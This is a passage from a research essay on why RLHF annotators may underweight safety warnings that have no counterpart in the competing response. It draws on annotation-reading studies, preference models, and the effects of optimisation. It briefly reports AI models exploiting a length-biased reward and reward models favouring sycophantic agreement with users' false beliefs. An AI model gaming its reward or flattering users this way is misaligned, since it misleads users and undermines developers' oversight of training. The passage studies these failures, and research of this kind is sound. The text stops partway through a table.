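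The preferred answers were systematically longer than the others, but clinicians gave failing scores for harmlessness to 49.7% of the longer answers and 22.6% of the shorter ones. Part of this difference may be because difficult cases call for long answers and also produce more mistakes.

The result most relevant to caveats is that refusal and escalation (directing the user to further medical help) predicted almost nothing, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.0002. Both features were rare, and a rare feature can't explain much of the total even if it matters a great deal when it occurs. But if only 5% of the pairs differed in refusal or escalation, and clinicians chose the more cautious answer in 75% of those pairs, the pseudo-$R^2$ would be about 0.009. With the same 5%, a value of 0.0002 corresponds to a split of roughly 54% to 46%, and the split would be closer to even if more pairs differed.

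The clinicians neither rewarded nor penalised these behaviours to any noticeable degree. This is consistent with a weight that has shrunk almost to zero, but not with a strong dislike of caution. It would also be consistent with clinicians rewarding necessary referrals and penalising those that avoid the question, because the two effects would cancel out. The researchers identified both behaviours with simple text rules, which can't distinguish necessary referrals from needless ones.

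To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need pairs of answers in which only one gives a warning that clinicians agreed beforehand was important. None of these datasets was built that way.

### What annotators read

A warning can also have no effect on a label simply because the annotator never reads it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 participants read 1,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, with three people judging each pair. The prompt and both responses were blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them.

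The annotators tended to skip words near the end of a response and rarely skipped any at the beginning. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. These were short texts, averaging 142 words for the original dataset's chosen responses and 130 for its rejected ones, and the researchers had left out the longest pairs. Caveats often come near the end of an answer, after the main advice. If the warfarin warning is the last sentence of Response B, some annotators will probably decide before they reach it.

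Skipping part of a response isn't necessarily a mistake. If a response starts by misunderstanding the question, there is little point in finishing it. Annotators who disagreed with each other had also read about the same share of the words as those who agreed. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that people may sometimes miss relevant information by skipping, and suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each response. Time pressure would probably make the problem worse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons that annotators rely on superficial features.

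Reading order also provides evidence about whether people compare the responses part by part, as the hypothesis requires. Participants reread something in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the rejected one in 25.4% and to the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who reread anything, 74% finished on the response they chose, as if to confirm the decision. Only about 18% went back and forth between the two responses.

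This looks more like forming an impression of each response in turn than carefully comparing their parts. The average participant made 2.5 moves between sections, just above the two needed to read the prompt and then each response once. People can still compare from memory, especially when the texts are short. An annotator who reads B straight after A can notice that B is less tidy without looking back, but is less likely to remember whether A mentioned blood thinners. If most annotators compare this way, they may match up the responses' length, layout and tone but not their content.

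People who reread a response agreed with each other more often, while those who went back and forth between the responses agreed less. The lower agreement probably reflects harder pairs, so it doesn't mean that close comparison leads to worse labels. The method itself may discourage people from checking one response against the other, because revealing text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading and shows only a small part of the text at a time.

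*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker in a laboratory to record 24 participants reading ordinary text. They read and rated the first response, then the second, then chose between them. Their eyes never rested on about half of the words, but readers normally take in many short and predictable words without looking directly at them. Participants spent slightly more time per word on responses labeled rejected than on those labeled chosen, so people don't always give the losing response less attention. But those labels came from the original dataset, not from the participants' own choices. The responses also averaged only 58 words, so participants had little opportunity to neglect the endings.

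Annotators who have to judge each response before choosing may read both more evenly. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show this, but a more recent study allows a comparison within one group of people. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers and tracked their eyes through their webcams. The workers asked language models about topics they had chosen. In 695 tasks they compared two responses side by side, and in another 641 they saw one response at a time.

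On average, the workers focused more on the early part of a response than on the rest, and this tendency was stronger with longer responses. When they saw only one response, they tended to reach the end early and had time to reread parts of it. Individual workers differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway through, and some barely read the response.

The further people read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it, though this levelled off among those who had read most of it. People may read on because they like a response, or they may come to like it because they have seen more of it. If the second explanation is even partly true, a response that puts its best point last is at a disadvantage.

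Chang and colleagues also tried to predict the workers' preferences. Reward models that saw only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used eye and mouse movements was right 64% of the time, and its predictions depended much more on how people had read than on length. The responses came from capable models and rarely had errors that someone new to the topic would notice. Longer responses can't have won very consistently in these pairs, or the text-only models would have predicted the winners more accurately.

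Incomplete reading can produce the same labels as alignable attribute bias. Suppose a quarter of annotators stop before they reach the warning and the rest give it full weight. The average retained weight is then 0.75, even though nobody has discounted anything they read. Showing that the warning counts for more when annotators judge responses alone would not rule out this explanation. People may read a single response more completely, as the workers in this study seem to have done, so the warning could count for more just because more of them saw it.

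## What a reward model learns from biased comparisons

A reward model learns the same scores from the same labels, whether annotators miss the warfarin warning or read it and discount it. A simple model of the annotator's choice lets us work out those scores.

### Adding the discount to the formula

The earlier formula for choices combined all of A's alignable advantages into a single number, $d$. Written out in full, it becomes

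$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k) + \lambda (u_A - u_B)$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two responses' values on shared dimension $k$, such as length, and $w_k$ is how much annotators care about that dimension. The last term, the discounted value of the unique attributes, is unchanged. When λ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with weighted features.

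This is an illustrative model. None of the annotator studies described so far estimated λ, and the numbers below are invented to show how the effect would work.

Suppose annotators value length at 0.4 per 100 words, value the warfarin warning at 1.5, and don't care about layout. Response A is 200 words longer than Response B, and only B has the warning.

| | Full weight (λ = 1) | Discounted (λ = 0.4) |
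|---|---|---|
| A's credit for length | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B's credit for the warning | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Log-odds of choosing A | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Chance of choosing A | 33% | 55% |

The discount turns a clear win for B into a narrow win for A, although annotators' values are the same in both columns.

Suppose developers collect labels on many pairs like this one, with lengths that vary freely and a warning in some of the responses. A reward model that scores each response by adding a term for length and a term for the warning can fit these labels perfectly. It learns the right weight for length but a weight of only 0.6 for the warning. Under the annotators' own values, a response needs 375 extra words to make up for a missing warning, but under the reward model it needs only 150. The reward model therefore gets the order wrong whenever the response without the warning is between 150 and 375 words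 longer, as A is.

Other pairs in the dataset can't correct this. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which studies agreement with users' false beliefs, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out that only "mixed" pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can move the scores of agreeing responses relative to corrective ones. For warnings, the mixed pairs are the ones in which the warning has no counterpart, so the discount applies to every comparison that could teach a reward model the value of including a warning.

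Real reward models don't receive a list of features, and they can go wrong in other ways. The ones that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured jargon far more than people did, which a reduced weight on warnings can't explain.

### Why more labels don't help

More labels reduce random error but don't remove the bias. With 100 labels on the painkiller pair, the estimated log-odds would have a standard error of about 0.2, and with 10,000 labels, about 0.02, but the estimate would still converge to +0.2 instead of −0.7.

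The bias can distort a reward model even if it affects only some annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the algebra for a different hypothesis, that stress changes what annotators prefer. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from affected annotators, and the effect shifts their chance of choosing A by $\delta$, the average chance shifts by $f\delta$ however many labels there are. If half the annotators in the painkiller case discount the warning, A wins 44% of the time. Annotators still choose B more often, but a reward model fitted to this pair, with the correct weight for length, would assign the warning a value of about 1.04 instead of 1.5.

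Annotators who share an employer and a set of instructions may also make similar mistakes. In one example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the estimate less precise than it looks but doesn't change the average shift.

### One number for two unknowns

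A developer who finds a fitted weight of 0.6 can't recover the true value by dividing it by λ, because λ can't be determined from the labels. A warning worth 1.5 with λ at 0.4 produces the same choices as a warning worth 1.0 with λ at 0.6, or one worth 0.6 with no bias, in which case the reward model is already right.

This is a small instance of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and tries to work out what the person wants. The observer has to split the behaviour into a set of goals and a "planner", which turns the goals into actions and includes any biases. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every set of goals is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner.

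They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as a perfectly rational person who wanted to do exactly what they did. For any explanation, there is also another of about the same complexity in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them. This part of their argument is less formal, since what counts as simple depends on the language of description.

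Both problems appear in the painkiller case. The simplest explanation of the labels, with one parameter fewer, is that λ is 1 and annotators care only moderately about the warning. Flipping both signs, so that the warning is worth −1.5 and λ is −0.4, also gives +0.6. Nobody would believe that annotators dislike warnings and choose them anyway, but the labels alone give no reason to reject this explanation.

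An experiment that changes only whether the warning has a counterpart in the other response can separate λ from the warning's value. This works if the warning is worth the same to an annotator whatever the other response contains, which is a fairly modest assumption.

Length and warnings also vary independently in the example, which makes the problem look easier than it is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, list the conditions under which preference data can reveal how much each feature of a response matters. One is that every combination of features has some chance of occurring. Their example is completeness and conciseness, which rarely occur together because complete answers are usually longer. If nearly all the responses with warnings are also long, developers may need a very large dataset to tell whether annotators are rewarding the warning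 or the length.

Their analysis also assumes, following Bradley–Terry, that an annotator assigns a reward to each response separately and then compares the two. Under alignable attribute bias, the credit B receives depends on what A contains. A developer who met all their conditions would therefore still get a reward model that learned the discounted value of the warning.

### When the choices run in a circle

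Caveats also differ in strength. Advice to check with a doctor about other medicines is weaker than a warning that names warfarin and bleeding. Labelers give this strength its full weight when both responses contain a caveat, because they can compare the two directly, but they discount the caveat when only one response has it. The same caveat therefore gets different credit in different pairs, and labelers' choices can form a cycle in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

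In an example with three responses, X, Y and Z, one unit of caveat strength and one unit of length are each worth 1. Length is measured as the difference from X's length, and λ is 0.4 when one response has no caveat.

| Response | Caveat strength | Length | True value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Y | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The three comparisons have these log-odds:

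- X beats Y by $(2 - 1) - 0.7 = 0.3$, because both have a caveat and its strength gets full weight.
- Y beats Z by $0.4 \times 1 - 0.3 = 0.1$.
- Z beats X by $1.0 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.2$.

No set of scores can reproduce this, because with one score per response the three differences (X minus Y, Y minus Z, Z minus X) must add up to zero, and here they add up to 0.6. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair takes 0.2 off each difference. The last column shows the resulting scores, where only the gaps matter. X and Z come out nearly tied, although X is better by a full point, and Y comes last, although it is almost as good as X.

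Developers would be unlikely to notice the circle from the training loss, because the Bradley–Terry fit reaches an average of 0.692 on these pairs and a model that could represent the circle would reach about 0.687. They would also need repeated labels to detect it, with about 130 votes on each of the three pairs to put the total of 0.6 two standard errors from zero. A dataset with only one pair per prompt contains no circles, however biased its annotators are.

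According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), circles like this arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Kivetz and Simonson produced them this way with computers and yogurt. Some newer methods can represent these circles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one, the General Preference Model, which scores each pair of responses instead of each response. It could reproduce all three results above, including the mistaken preference for Z over X.

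Another option is to clean the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to partly circular preferences, and corrects or down-weights labels in a circle if they contradict a trusted reward model. The full process, which combines people and language models, reached 93% agreement on objective questions, compared with 81% for human annotation alone, so it probably removes many ordinary mistakes. But if the trusted model had learned the scores in the table, its scores would support the label that X beats Y, barely separate X from Z, and contradict the correct label that Y beats Z.

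Unlike the painkiller pair, the circle rules out λ = 1 within this model. A developer who also knew the value of length, from pairs that differ only in length, could solve the three equations for λ. But a dataset without circles may still be biased, because when a caveat is either present or absent, one score per response fits the biased labels perfectly.

### A model in which only salient features count

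Two published models come close to this account. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people have a single ranking based on all the features of the items, but use only the features that stand out when they compare two items. If $x_{ik}$ is item $i$'s value on feature $k$ and $S(i,j)$ is the set of features that people use for the pair, then

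$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k \in S(i,j)} w_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})\Big)$$

The selection function is the rule that picks the features. Bower and Balzano propose one that keeps only the $t$ features on which the two items differ most. If it keeps every feature, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

They also prove when the weights can be learned. Each pair gives a list of feature differences between its two items, with zeros for the features people ignored. Across all pairs, these lists must span the whole feature space. For example, if people always compare responses on length and never on caveats, every list has a zero for caveats, and no number of labels can reveal the weight on caveats. If caveats are salient in only a few pairs, their weight can be learned but takes many more labels.

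In simulations with 100 items and 10 features, this kind of selection produced circular preferences and pairwise results that contradicted the true ranking. Bower and Balzano then generated data in which people used only the most salient feature, and fitted it with both the salient feature model and the ordinary model, which assumes that people use every feature. As the number of comparisons grew from 100 to 51,200, only the salient feature model became more accurate.

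The evidence from people is more mixed. In one dataset, people judged which of two US legislative districts was more compact, a property they find easy to recognise but hard to define. The researchers trained each model on 5,150 comparisons and checked it against people's rankings of larger sets of districts. The salient feature model matched those rankings better than the ordinary model in six of seven test sets. In one of those six, its average rank correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary model. But a neural network that scores each district separately also beat the ordinary model on all seven sets, so part of the salient feature model's advantage may come from flexibility rather than salience. In a second dataset, on shoes, the salient feature model did about as well as the ordinary one.

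None of the 48 sets of three districts that the researchers could check formed a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Seventeen sets had milder violations of transitivity. In one, A beat B 100% of the time and B beat C 67% of the time, yet A beat C only 70% of the time.

Bower and Balzano's selection function differs from an alignability account mainly in what makes a feature count. It uses the size of the difference between the two items, regardless of whether a feature of one has a counterpart in the other. Among X, Y and Z, every pair differs most in caveat strength. A person who used only that feature would rank all three correctly and would be most confident about X and Z, the pair ranked wrongly under the alignability account. The two accounts therefore disagree most about a response that leaves out something important, because the omission stands out under salience but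 loses weight under alignability.

Salience also depends on units. With length measured in hundreds of words, the painkiller responses differ by 2 on length and 1 on the warning, so length is more salient. With length measured in thousands of words, they differ by 0.2 on length, so the warning is more salient. Researchers who apply the salient feature model to text would have to justify their choice of scale. The model also keeps or drops each feature entirely, whereas λ allows a partial discount, which fits the experiments on memory and choice better.

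### A model in which attention is scarce

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the cost of paying attention. An annotator who had the time to examine everything would see a difference in value of $\Delta^*$ between two responses. The actual log-odds of the choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta^*$$

The attention multiplier $\beta$ is zero or more and is small when the relevant evidence is hard to find. The default $\eta$ covers anything that pushes the annotator towards one response without being evidence of its value, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format. Xing takes the equation's form from economic work on rational inattention, which treats information as something that takes effort to acquire, but presents the equation as a simplified description and doesn't derive it fully from that theory.

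An even split of votes can then mean either that the responses are about equally good or that one is much better in a way that few annotators notice. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in value. Xing is most concerned about the second case, because a subtle but dangerous flaw would produce the same even split.

Even when most annotators prefer the better response in every pair, uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the true values of three responses are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer the best response to each of the others 60% of the time, but they prefer the second-best to the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the second-best response first, because its large win over the worst outweighs the best response's two narrow wins. Xing proves that one score per response can fit the log-odds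 exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, which they don't in this example.

Xing's non-identification result parallels the problem with λ. If defaults can differ from pair to pair, any set of true values can explain any choices. Even without defaults, the choices fit every set of values that ranks each pair as the majority did. In Xing's notation, the labels identify only the sum $\eta + \beta\Delta^*$, not the two terms separately.

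Low attention also increases the number of labels a developer needs, even when the developer knows how much attention annotators gave, because the information in one label falls with the square of $\beta$. To tell whether a response is better or worse by one point, with at most a 5% chance of error, a developer needs at least 4 labels at full attention ($\beta = 1$) but more than 320 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

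Xing looked for circular patterns in 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The items were language models, and the log-odds came from how often visitors preferred one model's response to another's. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Random voting error alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and it produced 4.2% or more in fewer than 1 in 100 simulations.

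This is good evidence that no single score per model can fully explain the votes, but the misfit is tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Circles among models needn't reflect how a person compares two responses. If one model is better at code and another at poetry, and different pairs of models are compared on different prompts, the totals can form a circle even though every voter judged every pair correctly. Xing acknowledges that combining votes across prompts and people could explain the pattern.

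A second case study used a task with known right answers, in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference in angle on their choices varied sixfold from person to person. People answered in 1.4 seconds on average when the difference was largest and in 2.2 seconds when there was none, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. Xing suggests that annotation platforms release these times. They might not help with the warfarin warning, because an annotator who discounts or misses it may choose A just as quickly as someone with a good reason to choose A.

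In this model, attention ($\beta$) scales the whole difference between two responses, while λ scales only the unique part. The true difference in the painkiller case is −0.7. A low $\beta$ can shrink this towards zero, so that A wins 45% or 49% of the time, but it can't raise A's win rate above 50%. The discount on unique attributes can, because it doesn't reduce A's credit for length. Xing's formula can reproduce the 55% only with a default, which at full attention has to be 0.9, the amount the discount removed from the warning's value.

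The remedy also depends on which of the two accounts is right. Giving annotators more time or pointing out the warning should help if they miss it, but may not be enough if they see it and still underweight it.

### How optimisation enlarges the error

If the last stage of training works perfectly, the resulting language model has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

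Training starts from each response's probability under the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and raises or lowers it according to the response's score. The smaller the penalty weight $\tau$, the stronger the score's effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that an error of $\Delta r$ in the gap between two scores multiplies the odds of one response against the other by $e^{\Delta r/\tau}$. A shift in annotators' choices from 50% to 53% corresponds to a score gap of only 0.12, but when $\tau$ is 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

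Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often. B should score 0.7 higher than A according to the annotators' true values, but the biased reward model scores it 0.2 lower.

| Penalty weight τ | B's share with correct scores | B's share with biased scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 12% |

Annotators chose B 45% of the time, but the trained model can write it far less often, because training turns a slight preference in the scores into a strong one. Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. If they generate four and use the biased scores, they keep B only when all four are B, which happens 1 time in 16. With correct scores, they would keep B 15 times in 16.

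The biased reward model still gives 0.6 points for a warning, so training makes warnings more common if they are unrelated to length or anything else that earns points. Suppose 20% of the original model's responses contain a warning. With $\tau$ at 0.5, training on the biased scores raises this to 45%, whereas training on correct scores would raise it to 83%. Stronger optimisation narrows this gap, because both figures approach 100%. The error grows only where the reward model ranks responses in the wrong order, as it does with A and B.

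Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training makes a behaviour more common on a given prompt exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{r/\tau}$ among the original model's responses. Warnings can therefore become rarer even though a warning by itself raises the reward, if the original model puts them mostly in short, plain answers that score low for other reasons.

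One experiment tested the prediction on sycophancy. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, public reward models scored 64 generated responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The mathematics applies to any property of a response, so it also covers missing caveats.

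A trained model can follow even a leftover bias quite closely. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports experiments with a reward that favoured short responses, using four levels of correction from none to full. During training, responses became 35.2% shorter with no correction and 33.6% longer with full correction, and the two partial corrections fell in between. The paper treats the changes in both directions as the model exploiting the reward, since being shorter or longer did not make answers more correct.

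The damage could be greatest where warnings compete with other content for limited space. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that optimises a goal that omits some of the things people care about, in a world where more of one thing means less of another. They proved that if the system settles on a final state, everything the goal omits falls to its minimum, because resources spent on it could have gone to something the goal includes. Their result corresponds to λ = 0.

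A partial discount does much less damage. One of their examples limits the sum of the squared attributes. If we apply the same kind of limit to length (in hundreds of words) and the number of warnings, and use the weights from the painkiller case, the mix that scores highest at λ = 0.4 still delivers 95% of the value annotators could have had, compared with 26% at λ = 0. These figures depend on the chosen units and the shape of the limit, but they suggest that a moderate bias may lose little value on average and do its harm in particular cases, such as that of a patient on warfarin.

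Standard tests of reward models might not reveal any of this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that developers test a reward model on one set of responses, but the language model produces different ones during training. If no two responses in the test set differ by more than 150 words, the biased reward model ranks every pair correctly on length and warnings. The mistakes appear only once training has pushed the language model towards longer answers. Two reward models that rank every pair in the same order can still produce different language models, because training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

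A test set with longer responses wouldn't necessarily help if its labels also came from side-by-side comparisons. On the painkiller pair, the biased reward model would match 55% of those labels, while one with the correct values would match only 45%.

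## How to tell this bias from other explanations

An annotator who picks Response A may have discounted Response B's warfarin warning because A has nothing to match it. The annotator may also have stopped reading before the warning, been unable to tell whether it was right, disliked its cautious tone, assumed from A's length that A covered everything, or failed to notice that A lacked a warning. The label is the same in every case. To isolate the bias, an experiment would have people compare model responses and vary only whether a detail in one response has a counterpart in the other, but nobody appears to have published one.

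### The nearest experiments

In the closest study, *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a new annotation interface that split each response into short claims and drew links between similar claims in the two responses, leaving claims without a match unlinked. Each of 160 people judged five pairs with this interface and five as plain text. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels 66.3% of the time with the interface and 61.6% with plain text. Choices took 18 seconds longer on average with the interface.

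The screen also faded the less relevant claims, so the links may not be what helped. Shi and colleagues didn't measure whether linked claims swayed people more than unlinked ones. If the alignability account is right, the links could strengthen the bias, because they show which claims have counterparts. The accuracy figures couldn't reveal this, since the "correct" answers were also side-by-side labels. The researchers had also removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words and questions that needed specialist knowledge. The painkiller pair would have been removed for its difference in length, and probably for needing specialist knowledge too.

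*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, a 2024 paper on joint preferences, had people compare responses to different instructions as well as responses to the same one, for example by judging which of two paragraphs a model had summarised better. Using different instructions changes how much the two responses have in common, but also nearly everything else. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) uses structural alignment theory to design Mocha, a tool that helps people label data by showing them altered examples, but doesn't test the theory on preference labels.

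Some indirect evidence suggests that people match up the form of two responses more easily than their content. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their agreement was 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference may also have arisen because annotators understood "meaning" in different ways.

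### Five other reasons to choose the longer answer

The reading studies found that people tend to skip the ends of responses, which is where warnings often are. Skipping one passage has a different effect from general carelessness, which Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe with a simple formula. If careful annotators choose A with probability $p$, an annotator with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses A with probability

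$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

An $\eta$ of 1 means full care, and 0 means choosing at random. Carelessness, like low attention in Xing's model, therefore can't push A's share above 50% when careful annotators prefer B. Skipping the warning can raise it above 50%, because someone who misses the warning still sees that A is longer. If 61% of annotators missed the warning in the earlier example and the rest gave it full weight, A would win 55% of the time, the same share as when everyone reads the warning and discounts it.

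Careless annotators may also be less neutral than the formula assumes. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did.

An annotator may read the warning but have reasons to give it little weight. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers often can't tell whether a claim is accurate, and it's reasonable to trust an unverified warning only partly. Hedged answers also had a lower win rate in Zhou and colleagues' data, which suggests that some annotators may dislike caution.

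Relying on length can be sensible too, since a longer answer usually covers more. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) discusses earlier findings that people judge an option more strongly when they have more information about it. This happens when the same person sees options with different amounts of information, but often not when each person sees only one option. Length could therefore matter more in side-by-side judging for a reason unrelated to alignability.

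The remaining explanation is omission neglect, the tendency to overlook missing information. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues asked 83 students to read about a car, Brand A, with three good points, and then list the attributes that matter most in a car. Students who saw only Brand A listed an average of 1.53 of its attributes and 0.88 of the attributes its description left out. (The researchers halved the second count because there were twice as many omitted attributes.) Students who also read about Brand B, which had six different good points, listed the two kinds about equally, at 1.30 and 1.31. They rated Brand A at 0.66 on a scale from −4 to 4, while students who saw it alone rated it at 1.29.

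Comparing the two descriptions helped these students notice what Brand A's lacked. The descriptions had no alignable differences, since both gave the price as under $12,000, and neither did the pairs that Houston and colleagues used. So although the result seems to conflict with the alignability account, it doesn't settle what would happen with the painkiller pair, where A is also longer.

Omission neglect can't easily explain the circular choices of Kivetz and Simonson's respondents, who nearly always remembered which values were missing. It is a more plausible explanation for annotators' choices, because prose doesn't mark missing information the way a table does with a blank cell. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes the same problem in AI-generated search answers, where nothing on the page prompts the reader to look for important context that the answer left out.

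AI judges seem especially prone to overlooking omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score correct clinical notes and versions with one known error. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. In a separate study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. An experiment on AI judges would therefore be a poor substitute for one on people.

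Each explanation makes at least one prediction that the alignability account doesn't.

| Explanation | Evidence | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Alignable attribute bias | Kivetz and Simonson, for products | A counterpart in A raises the warning's weight side by side, but not when people judge each response alone |
| Annotators skip the warning | de Langis and colleagues | Moving the warning to the start raises its weight in both kinds of judging |
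| They can't tell if it's right | Hosking and colleagues | A note that an expert has checked both responses raises its weight in both kinds of judging |
| They dislike hedging | Zhou and colleagues | If two responses are otherwise identical, the one with the warning usually loses |
| They take length as a sign of completeness | Yang and colleagues | Showing that A has no safety advice lowers the weight of length, not the discount on the warning |
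| They don't notice the omission | Sanbonmatsu and colleagues | Pointing out the omission lowers A's rating even when people see only A |

Several of these may be true at once, so a good experiment should estimate how much each contributes.

### Giving the missing warning a counterpart

Researchers could add a line headed "Safety notes" to both ibuprofen responses. In B the line would contain the warfarin warning, and in A it would read "none given". The medical content of the responses wouldn't change, but A would now have a line to compare with the warning in B.

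The obvious flaw is that a heading also draws attention to the warning. An annotator who would have skipped the warning might now read it and give it more weight for a reason unrelated to alignment. A third version, with the heading only in B, can control for this.

| Version | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | no safety line | warning in an ordinary sentence |
| Heading in B only | no safety line | "Safety notes" and the warning |
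| Heading in both | "Safety notes: none given" | "Safety notes" and the warning |

If the warning gains weight from the plain version to the one with a heading only in B, the likely cause is attention. B is identical in the last two versions, so any further gain must come from the line in A. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a similar design. People judged the same pairs of responses containing advertising with and without a label, in random order, so the researchers could attribute differences to the label.

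The line in A could still confound the results, because annotators may find "none given" careless or odd, or give the omission too much weight once they can see it. Wright, Clarkson and Kardes (2015), in *The Effects of Omitting-Then-Revealing Product Attribute Information*, set out to test whether revealing a missing attribute leads consumers to overcorrect. To check for this, researchers need a separate group in which each person sees and rates only one of the two responses. If A's rating drops when it includes the line, the line affects people even without a comparison. The alignability account predicts little or no drop.

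Forced choices alone make it hard to tell whether the side-by-side format inflated an attribute's importance. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographics, found that one design attribute accounted for 58.5% of the relative importance in people's forced choices. The paper acknowledges that this figure shouldn't be applied beyond side-by-side comparison, and that also having people rate the designs would have shown more directly whether the format inflated it.

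The wording also matters, because annotators have to read "none given" as a fact about A (it contains no safety advice), not as missing information. Kivetz and Simonson marked missing values with either "Information Unavailable" or dashes and saw no noticeable difference. A less conspicuous format didn't weaken the effect either, so marking a value as missing doesn't give the attribute a counterpart. Researchers could ask a few people beforehand how they read "none given", and use a fuller sentence if necessary.

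The rest of the design should separate the other explanations:

- Response A has either 150 or 350 words but makes the same points, so length varies without the content.
- The warning comes either near the start of B or at the end.
- Some pairs leave the warning out of B, which gives a baseline for measuring its effect. In the version with headings in both, B then also reads "none given".
- Half the annotators read a note that an expert has checked every statement.
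- Each response appears first equally often.

Order can have a large effect on which option people choose. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 128,151 paired choices between proposals for regulating AI, people picked the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time. If B always came second, an effect of that size could easily be mistaken for raters giving less weight to B's warning.

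Researchers would have to write the pairs themselves for several dozen prompts, using warnings that clinicians have approved. Advice to seek further care remained rare even in the longer cases that Elhassan and colleagues analysed, where answers failed on safety more often.

Annotators may not give reliable answers when asked why they chose A. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of responses and then explain their choices. On 200 occasions, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

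It is more useful to ask what annotators perceive. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of AI judges, separates perception (how a judge compares two responses on each attribute) from prioritisation (how much each comparison counts in the verdict). Researchers could ask a separate group of people which response says more about safety. If nearly everyone answers B in all three versions, but annotators prefer B more often when A has the line, they probably see the difference in every version but weigh it differently.

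### Estimating the retained weight

The warning's weight is the change in B's log-odds of winning when researchers add the warning to B. The retained weight λ is then

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\text{weight of the warning with a heading in B only}}{\text{weight of the warning with headings in both}}$$

With the invented values from the painkiller example, where A's extra length is worth 0.8, the results would be as follows.

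| Pair | B wins | Log-odds for B |
|---|---|---|
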